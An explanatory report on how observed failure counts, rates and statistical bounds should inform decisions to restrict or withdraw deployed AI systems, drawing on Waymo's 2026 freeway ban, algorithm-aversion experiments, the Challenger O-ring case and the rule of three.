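# How many observed failures should change a deployment decision about an AI system

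## What can a count of failures say about a deployed AI system?

A deployment decision about an AI system that has already been released is a choice to keep it running, watch it more closely, restrict it, roll it back to an earlier version or withdraw it. Companies and regulators face this choice when, for example, a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice or a driverless car turns into a closed road. Often their evidence is only a count, such as three failures this week or forty since launch.

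*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible actions into five groups, most of which stop short of switching the system off. A developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones. It can also cap the number of requests per hour, weaken or remove a feature (by filtering outputs, say, or limiting how far an agent acts on its own), forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. These actions can be combined, but they all require the developer to control access, which it no longer does once anyone can download the model. Rolling back is not always safe, because the earlier version may have the same fault, and the paper allows for withdrawing previous versions too. It also expects withdrawal to get harder over time. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its language model Galactica after three days, before many other products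 depended on either.

A November 2026 decision about robotaxis fell in the middle of this range. On November 5, three driverless taxis run by Waymo entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on November 11, while rides on ordinary streets continued (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The Burlingame cars hit nothing and hurt nobody, and Waymo reports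 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Whether the four cars' errors justified the order depends on what those errors are evidence of.

### What gets counted

A *failure* is one occasion on which the system does what its operator has defined as unacceptable, whether or not harm follows. The definition has to come first, because it can change the count several-fold. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read reports of 736 crashes that driverless-car companies had filed with the US government. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of those crashes, about 160, to the police. The companies also had to report much smaller events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

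An *incident* is a failure, or a group of failures with one cause, that someone has noticed and recorded. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The three Burlingame failures were each a near miss, and together they were probably one incident.

Other bodies define incidents differently. *Name it to tame it* explains that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that plausibly could. Burlingame would presumably count as a hazard. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that regulations and databases differ on whether to include near misses, although international aviation rules require investigators to look into them and the Basel II banking rules treat them as input to risk management. Totals from two databases can't be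 compared until someone has checked which events each one includes.

### From a count to a rate

*Exposure* is how much the system has been used, in miles, conversations, tasks or doses. The *failure rate* is failures divided by exposure. A system with seven failures in 10 million uses has a rate of 0.7 per million. A system with two failures in 100,000 uses has a rate of 20 per million, so it failed almost thirty times as often despite having fewer failures.

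Real data can reverse a ranking in the same way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed California records from December 2017 to November 2019 on disengagements, meaning occasions when a test car left autonomous mode. (A disengagement is not a crash.)

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
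| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo has the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove far more miles than the others. Zoox has about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but seven times the rate.

The number of failures and the failure rate can also move in opposite directions. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The exposure, meaning all conversations in which users sought this support, grew from about 4 million to 12 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of failures rose by two thirds.

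These figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published numbers for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated their own uncertainties, the combination of rising use and a falling rate got 59% of the weight. A raw count would still have been less useful to them. In one public incident database, the number of matching harms rose from 2 to more than 10,000 in a year, almost entirely because of two entries that each summarised many cases.

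Whether the total or the rate matters more depends on the decision. The total measures harm to the public, while the rate is more useful for judging whether the system has got worse. The rate must be compared with a *baseline rate*, such as that of human drivers or of the previous software version. For Waymo, IIHS counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

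### How much chance can do

Small samples are a problem because failures come irregularly even when nothing about the system has changed. The standard first model of that irregularity is the Poisson distribution. It takes one input, the expected number of failures $\lambda$, which is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of seeing exactly $k$ failures is then

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

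where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$ (with $0! = 1$).

Suppose the acceptable baseline is one failure per million tasks, and an AI agent has just done a million tasks. Then $\lambda = 1$. The formula gives a 36.8% chance of no failures, 36.8% of exactly one and 18.4% of exactly two. What remains, about 8%, is the chance of three or more. An operator who sees three failures where the baseline predicts one may feel that the rate has tripled, yet an unchanged system would produce a count at least that high in roughly one such period out of twelve. (The 8% is the probability of the data given an unchanged rate. It is not the probability that the rate is unchanged, which also depends on how likely a change was beforehand.)

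Under the model, a small count can also be informative. If the system with two failures in 100,000 uses had a true rate of 0.7 per million, we would expect 0.07 failures, and would see two or more only about 0.2% of the time. Two failures are enough to make that low rate hard to believe, though they leave the true rate very uncertain. Chance matters less with larger counts. At the human crash rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, give or take about 14, and the 64 observed are far outside that range.

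All of this assumes that failures are independent, so that one does not make another more likely, and that the failure rate per unit of exposure stays constant.

Both assumptions often fail. Three cars entering the same closure on the same day are hardly independent failures, and a single defect that causes many failures makes clusters much more likely than the formula implies. The disengagement records have a milder version of this problem. Pan and colleagues computed a dispersion statistic, which should be near 1 if the Poisson model fits, and got 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, so monthly counts were two to three times as variable as the model predicts. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be drifting down under plain Poisson assumptions, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero after allowing for the extra variability.

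The failure rate may not stay constant, because any software update, new city or new kind of user can change it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore recommends resetting monitoring thresholds after major system changes. For a self-driving car, miles driven with last year's software are weak evidence about the current version's failure rate.

### Two ways to be wrong

An operator who uses a failure count to decide when to act can make two mistakes. A *false alarm* is a signal to act when the failure rate is acceptable. A *missed rise* is an increase in the failure rate that produces no signal. For example, over the same million tasks, with the same baseline of one expected failure, the operator might want to catch a tripling of the rate, to three expected failures. The operator then has to choose the count at which to act.

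| Act when the count reaches | False alarm (rate unchanged) | Missed rise (rate tripled) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 42% |
| 4 | 2% | 65% |

Changing the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. For example, a rule of waiting for four failures before reacting misses a tripled failure rate about two times in three. Observing more tasks can reduce both errors. After ten million tasks, the expected counts are 10 failures at the original rate and 30 at the tripled rate, and a threshold of 18 gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time and misses the increase 0.7% of the time. By then, however, a system whose rate has tripled will have failed about 30 times.

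The size of the rise also matters. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, simulates a system that handles 2,000 tasks and whose failure rate jumps halfway through. When the rate went from 2% to 20%, an automatic monitor raised the alarm in every run, after 55 further tasks on average. When it went from 2% to 8%, the monitor caught the rise in only 45% of runs. Scarce data can't fully explain the misses, some of which come from the monitor's design. A fourfold rise means about 80 failures in the second thousand tasks, where the old rate predicts 20, and anyone comparing the two halves afterwards would see it. A monitor has to detect the rise during operation, without information about when or whether it happened.

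The right row of the table depends on how much harm each error would do, so there is no formula for choosing it. A needless pause does much less harm in a film-recommendation service than in a system that hospitals rely on.

### What else a failure is evidence about

So far, this report has treated each failure only as an addition to a count. A failure can also be relevant to three things besides the failure rate, and the Waymo order makes little sense without them.

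The November events provided almost no evidence about the rate itself. The Burlingame cars had no collision, so the crash figures did not change. Even a count of incursions should be divided by the number of freeway closures the cars came across, rather than by miles, because most miles contain no closures.

The closures were much stronger evidence of a defect. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 over the same problem. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents, after which the company issued a software recall for about 4,000 cars. According to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), the driving system could miss closure signs, or prioritize avoiding another hazard and drive into the work zone. Once engineers have found a mechanism like that, it hardly matters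 whether 13 is a high number for the mileage, because every car with that software has the fault, and it will produce failures wherever the conditions recur.

A failure can also show how large the harm might be. A car that drives at freeway speed through a lane where people are working could kill several of them, even if it happens to hit nobody. A near miss may therefore be the best available information about the worst case, even though it doesn't add to the injury count.

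Failures can also show how well the operator oversees the system, which includes noticing failures, repairing them and checking the repairs. Waymo had found the construction-zone problem, restricted its own service, filed the recall and resumed freeway rides later in the year. Then three cars drove into a closure in one day. The DMV complained, as Potter reported it, of "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrective measures had not fixed. A first failure of some kind is mostly evidence about the system, but the same failure after an announced repair is also evidence about the people who declared it repaired, and their next assurance deserves less trust. The DMV's terms for reopening the freeways fit that reading. It asked Waymo to prove that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and set no target for crashes per mile.

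## Do people overreact when an AI system fails?

In a real deployment decision, nobody quite knows how large the reaction to failures should be, because the system's true failure rate is uncertain. This makes it hard to judge whether California's regulator overreacted, as a supporter of Waymo might claim, when it took the company off the freeways after failures that hurt nobody. Psychologists can avoid this problem by setting a task in which they know which choice is better, and then watching what people choose after seeing errors.

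### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants decided whether a human or a statistical model would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In three, participants played a university admissions officer and used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real MBA students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. The model was a formula fitted to past data, and it used the same information as the participants.

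Most of the experiments randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group made practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts next to the true answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own in the paid rounds. (In one experiment, the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's forecasts.) In the first experiment, participants earned $1 for each of their ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The airline experiments had a single paid forecast, worth $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

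The largest experiment used the airline task and had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a page on a teaching site, recomputes the experiment's results from the original data.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

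With the rows pooled, 57% of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. The gap was larger in the first MBA experiment. Seeing their own errors made no clear difference to people's bets. According to *Replication report resources*, from the same teaching site, Jung and Seiter repeated the airline experiment in 2021 and found an effect about as large as the original.

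Betting on oneself was a mistake here because the bonus depended only on accuracy, and the model was more accurate. In the largest experiment, the model's forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants' by 8.3, so betting on the model would have earned them 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for betting on themselves. The advantage was smaller in the MBA task, where people's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's. Of the participants who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allow this comparison.

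It is less clear that people misjudged the model. The control group in the largest experiment expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it really managed 6. People who had watched it expected about 15, so on this point experience made them more realistic. On average error they became too pessimistic. The group that saw both forecasters guessed that the model missed by 6.5 ranks, while the control group guessed 5.1 and the truth was about 4.4. But the same group guessed 8.3 for themselves, which was almost exactly right. On average, then, they still believed that the model was more accurate, and 58% of them bet on themselves anyway. (Group averages can hide a lot of variation between people, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people with equal confidence in both forecasters chose the human.)

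So at least part of the effect is in what people choose, not in what they believe. According to the business school Chicago Booth, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed that a first unit of error bothers people more than a fifteenth, so people will accept worse forecasts on average for a better chance of a near-perfect one. This explanation doesn't fully fit the 2015 results, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast.

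Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That may be true in general, but it couldn't help them here because they got no feedback during the paid rounds.

### Before and after the first error

Many later authors cite these experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who had not yet seen an algorithm fail gave its advice more weight than human advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. People moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's number but only 30% of the way towards the identical human number. Similar gaps appeared when people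 forecast the ranking of pop songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. The 119 researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected, on average, that people would prefer the human advice.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task, without showing anyone a track record. People chose the model's forecast over another participant's in 88% of choices, and over their own in 66%. People seem to start with fairly high trust in a model and withdraw some of it once they see errors, which would make the two sets of results consistent. Some apparent distrust of algorithms also seems to be just confidence in oneself, since people chose the model less often when the alternative was their own forecast.

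In another of these experiments, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. This is mildly worrying because experts usually make deployment decisions.

Reactions to errors depend on what people can compare them with. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which participants learned how large a forecaster's earlier errors had been. They did not abandon the AI when its error matched the human's, but turned away from it when its error was larger than they expected from a human. The paper calls this updating "quite rationally". Practice also seems to reduce aversion. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues had people forecast share prices over 40 rounds with help from an algorithm that was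 right 70% of the time. Aversion fell when people received feedback and pay after each round. Some control also makes errors easier to accept. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cade Massey described experiments in which people could move the model's forecast up or down by five. They liked this much more than an all-or-nothing choice, and did not necessarily lose confidence when the combined forecast was wrong.

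How harshly people judge an algorithm's error also depends on whether algorithms are the customary method. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. Participants rated the seriousness of the error and their concern about it on a six-point scale. When the story presented human officers as the customary method, the algorithm's error scored 5.01 and the human's identical error 4.23. When algorithms were customary, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank by more than half. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because the story also said the customary method had been used for ten years, which gives it something of a track record.

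Recent meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, find modest average resistance to AI that varies a lot with the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Another meta-analysis covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 people, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no systematic preference for human answers when people evaluated answers to economic questions. These results matter for whether people will adopt AI, but they are weaker evidence about what people do after a failure because they mostly measure general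 preferences between AI and humans.

### Blaming the other systems

A failure can also reduce trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, on government uses of AI such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. Participants learned of a mistake by an algorithm or a person, then judged another algorithm or person. They generalized the mistake more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems resemble each other more than people do. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four more experiments and attributed it largely to a view of AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes.

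Whether it is a mistake to trust one AI system less because another failed depends on how similar the two are. Robotaxis with the same software are near copies, as Waymo's construction-zone recall showed, so a fault in one is good evidence about the others, whereas a caseworker's mistake is poor evidence about a colleague with different habits. Two chatbots from different companies may run on the same underlying model, so a single defect could cause failures in both. But if two products share neither software nor training data, most of the loss of trust is unjustified, and a careful operator suffers for a careless one's failure. An operator deciding whether a rival's failure should affect its own deployment has to find out what the two systems share besides the label "AI".

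People also misjudge what one failure implies about a system's performance on other tasks. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) uses the term projection for people's assumption that an AI finds hard what a human finds hard, which makes a failure on an easy task look like proof of general incompetence. That inference often works for people, since someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do calculus. But an AI can fail at tasks humans find easy and still succeed at ones they find hard. In the paper's lab experiments, projection distorted beliefs and could lead to poor decisions about adopting the AI. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost trust when its wrong answers were less like those a human would give, even though these answers were no more informative about its quality. Projection can also produce too much trust, because a success on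 a task that humans find hard looks like proof of general competence.

### The safety people want from driverless cars

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants, on how safe driverless cars must be before people would use them. Participants wanted very high levels of safety, which the paper describes as potentially unrealistic. This is partly due to algorithm aversion and partly because most people believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they crash a third as often as the average driver will see a car that halves the average crash rate as less safe than their own driving. Attempts to correct these biases had little success.

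In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, varied whether humans or computers did the driving, and asked whether each risk was acceptable. Participants found driverless cars as acceptable as human-driven ones only if they were four to five times as safe. Waymo would have failed that standard, since it is about 3.2 times as safe as human drivers based on IIHS's count of police-reportable crashes. Replacing such a fleet with human drivers would mean nearly three more crashes per million miles.

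People can reasonably want self-driving cars to be somewhat safer than human drivers. The estimated crash rate might be wrong, and the next software version might be worse. A passenger also can't slow down when the road looks dangerous, as a driver can. And a person who drives more safely than average would be less safe in a car that only matches the average. But this last argument doesn't apply to everyone who makes it, because at most half of drivers can be better than the median. For a regulator, the relevant comparison is with the drivers the cars would replace, including drunk and tired drivers.

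### When the word fits

A reaction is too strong if it goes further than the evidence and the stakes support. Reactions in the 2015 experiments were too strong by this standard because the better forecaster was known, the stakes were a bonus of at most $10, and the participants who saw both forecasters had a fair sample of each one's work. Deployment decisions differ from these experiments in ways that mostly make it harder to argue that people are overreacting.

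The most important difference is the size and kind of error. Missing a state's rank by four places is ordinary for any forecaster and reveals no defect, so one more miss of that size should hardly change anybody's mind. A car that drives into a closed lane may have a defect, as Waymo's did, so even a single occurrence can justify a large change of belief. How large depends on what one believed before, and can be calculated. It would be a mistake to apply a result about noisy forecasts to a failure like this. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton he suspected that people become even more averse to algorithms when the stakes are high, but the team was still running that study at the time.

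The comparison with humans is also not entirely fair, because the same error can indicate a wider problem when an algorithm makes it. Tariq and colleagues held the error constant and changed only who made it, which is a natural way to test for bias. But an admissions officer who misses 16 of 30 failing students is a problem for one office, while an algorithm that misses as many may be a problem for every college that uses it. A harsher judgment of the algorithm could reflect that difference, although participants may not have been thinking of it.

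The public, however, usually sees a less representative sample than the participants did. The participants saw the model's good forecasts along with its bad ones, while newspaper readers learn about the car in the closed lane but not about the millions of ordinary miles. If people lose trust after watching a fair sample of a good model's work, they'll probably lose more after a sample that contains only failures. At least those readers who treat the number of stories as a measure of the failure rate do seem to overreact.

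### Reacting too little

By the same standard, a reaction can also be too weak, and there is good evidence that people make this mistake too. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Half the students read a description of the odds, and 36% of them took the gamble. The other half had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons to see sample outcomes, for as long as they liked, before choosing, and 72% of them took it.

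Much of the difference comes from small samples. The typical student drew about 15 outcomes in total before choosing. If seven of those came from the risky button, the chance of never seeing the large loss was $0.9^7$, or 48%. Recent draws also influenced students more than earlier ones, so a loss seen early would have counted for less by the time they chose.

An operator who watches an AI system run smoothly every day is learning from experience in this sense, while a member of the public who reads about a possible catastrophe is relying on a description. The experiment suggests they would disagree about the same system even if both were honest, with the operator giving the rare failure too little weight. It also suggests that one person could be too relaxed before a failure, too alarmed just after it and too relaxed again a year later. However, students choosing between gambles for small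 sums are very different from a company's safety team, which has incident statistics as well as its own memory.

Organisations can underreact even when they can see the warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan shows that engineers had known of damage to the O-rings since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but each time it appeared, engineers analysed it, found a remaining margin of safety and classed it as an acceptable risk. That decision then became a precedent for accepting slightly worse damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, every step followed NASA's own procedures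 and nobody had to hide anything.

This is a single case, and Vaughan chose it because it ended in disaster. Organisations also accept many anomalies that turn out to be harmless, but people rarely write books about those. Experiments offer some support for the underlying psychology. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants evaluated the manager of a spacecraft project. Participants treated a near miss as a success, judging a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had no trouble, and much more favourably than one whose mission failed.

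An AI operator could fall into the same pattern when a known failure keeps recurring without harm. The first time, the operator investigates. By the tenth time, the failure has a name and a standard reply, and the operator cites the lack of harm so far as a reason to leave the system alone. That is a good reason if the failure can't cause harm, but not if harm depends on a condition that hasn't occurred yet, such as workers being in a closed lane when a self-driving car enters it.

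For Challenger, the missing condition was cold. The evening before the launch, with near-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying. Managers looked only at the seven earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear relation to temperature, since damage had occurred on warm days too. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 0.3%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the investigators already knew which pattern to look for. Still, including the undamaged flights would have made the warning clear.

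## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

The shuttle flights without O-ring damage turned out to be evidence too, and so is every conversation, task or mile in which an AI system does nothing wrong. An operator whose system has never failed will want to know how low a failure rate that record shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and that one trial has no influence on the next. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. A system with a high failure rate would rarely manage a long clean run, so such a run counts against high values of $p$. The usual convention is to rule out all values that would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

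$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about $-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an AI agent completes n tasks without a failure, the *rule of three* puts the 95% *upper bound* on its failure rate at about 3/n. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that level of confidence. After 300 tasks without a failure, the agent could still be failing once in 100 tasks. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

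The 95% is not the probability that the system is good enough. The bound also assumes that the operator fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the data only once, after the last trial. The trials have to resemble real use, because an operator might learn little more from 30,000 slight variations on one prompt than from the first few.

It is still possible to show that the rate is low after a few failures, but it takes more trials. With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the rate is $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of failures at which the Poisson formula gives a 5% chance of seeing $k$ or fewer. For one failure, $\lambda$ solves $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.05$, which gives $\lambda \approx 4.74$.

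| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Observed rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 | 1 in 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 | 1 in 31,500 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 | 1 in 25,800 |

In the last row, the system has failed about once per 26,000 trials, yet the data barely rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The upper bound moves closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate, from 2.6 times that rate with three failures to 1.7 times with ten.

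A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which is twice as good as required, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. It would have a 46% chance of passing a longer test that allows up to three failures in 77,500 trials. The operator has to choose between these tests beforehand, because starting with the short one and extending it after a failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

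### Why a comparison needs more data

Operators often need to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one, which is harder to establish. Suppose the old version would fail 100 times over some amount of use, and the new one fails 20% less often. The new version will fail about 80 times, but chance typically moves such a count by about 9 in either direction, and sometimes by twice that, so the difference of 20 is barely detectable. If the new version fails only 10% less often, the difference shrinks to 10 while the random variation stays about the same. Because that variation grows only with the square root of the count, detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as much data.

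Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, give a formula for this. If $A$ is the improvement as a fraction, the test has to run until the baseline would have produced about

$$N = (1-A)\left(\frac{2.49}{A}\right)^2$$

failures. The 2.49 comes from accepting a 5% risk of declaring an improvement where there is none, and asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table applies the formula to an AI agent whose baseline is one failure per 10,000 tasks, and to US road deaths, of which there were 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013.

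| Improvement over the baseline | Failures the baseline would produce | Tasks for the agent | Miles for road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 124 | 1.2 million | 11 billion |
| 10% | 557 | 5.6 million | 51 billion |
| 5% | 2,350 | 23.5 million | 215 billion |

Showing that the agent's failure rate is 20% below its baseline therefore takes about 40 times as many tasks as bounding the rate at the baseline with a failure-free run. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the baseline is known exactly. If the operator also has to measure the old version's failure rate, detecting the 20% improvement takes about 2.8 million tasks per version.

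By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover that distance in about 12.5 years, but would need about 500 years to show a 20% improvement. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. More frequent events require far less driving to test. The fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to match the human rates for those events.

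In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would finish in 14 years a task that takes 400 in the report. He has a point, since the number of years depends entirely on the fleet assumed, but the number of miles required stays the same. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they match the 100-car fleet's yearly mileage in under six weeks. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

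Testing a weaker claim can take fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock mention a test of *non-inferiority*, which only has to show that the cars are not worse than humans by more than some small margin. Such a test can finish early if the cars are much better than humans. A test for improvement can also finish early if the system prevents most of its baseline's failures, because a difference that large is soon detectable.

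### What Waymo's miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences, and the 95% Poisson intervals treat the human rate as exact.

| Severity | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
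|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's own intervals also allow for uncertainty in the human rate. This uncertainty barely affects the intervals, because people drive billions of miles in these cities and the human counts are large. When Waymo varied the size of the human sample, the interval hardly changed once the sample exceeded 100 million miles.

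All three comparisons are therefore settled as far as chance is concerned. That includes crashes with serious injuries, although there were only three of them. (Waymo classifies these from police reports and leaves a case out while it has no report, so the count could still rise a little. A fourth crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.)

The counts are again small for single cities and types of crash. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles and human drivers would have had about two. By the rule of three, zero crashes in that distance is compatible with a rate as high as one per 2.9 million miles, which is more than one and a half times the human rate. Across all cities, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, and that difference could easily be luck.

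The data can't yet show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271 million miles. If none of its three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. If one was fatal, the bound would be 1.7. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just match what Kalra and Paddock asked for as a first step, and the national rate is a poor benchmark for city streets. The low rate of serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, but this infers the rate of one kind of crash from that of another. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its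 system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Sampling error is now a small part of the uncertainty about injuries, and most of the remaining disagreement is about the human rate. Many crashes involving human drivers go unreported to police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. For injury crashes, Waymo corrects for this using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, though it acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

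The human rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate for comparison because its own rate counts each of its cars that crashes. Someone who compared Waymo's cars with the crash rate instead would underestimate the human rate by about 40%.

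The comparison also depends on which human drivers and roads the benchmark includes. The average includes drunk drivers, and some people would rather compare Waymo with sober drivers. There are no good data on how many miles sober people drive, but a rough check is possible. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing 41% of the 58 expected serious crashes leaves 34, and Waymo's reduction falls from 95% to 91%. The age of the cars matters too, because new cars protect people better than old ones. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

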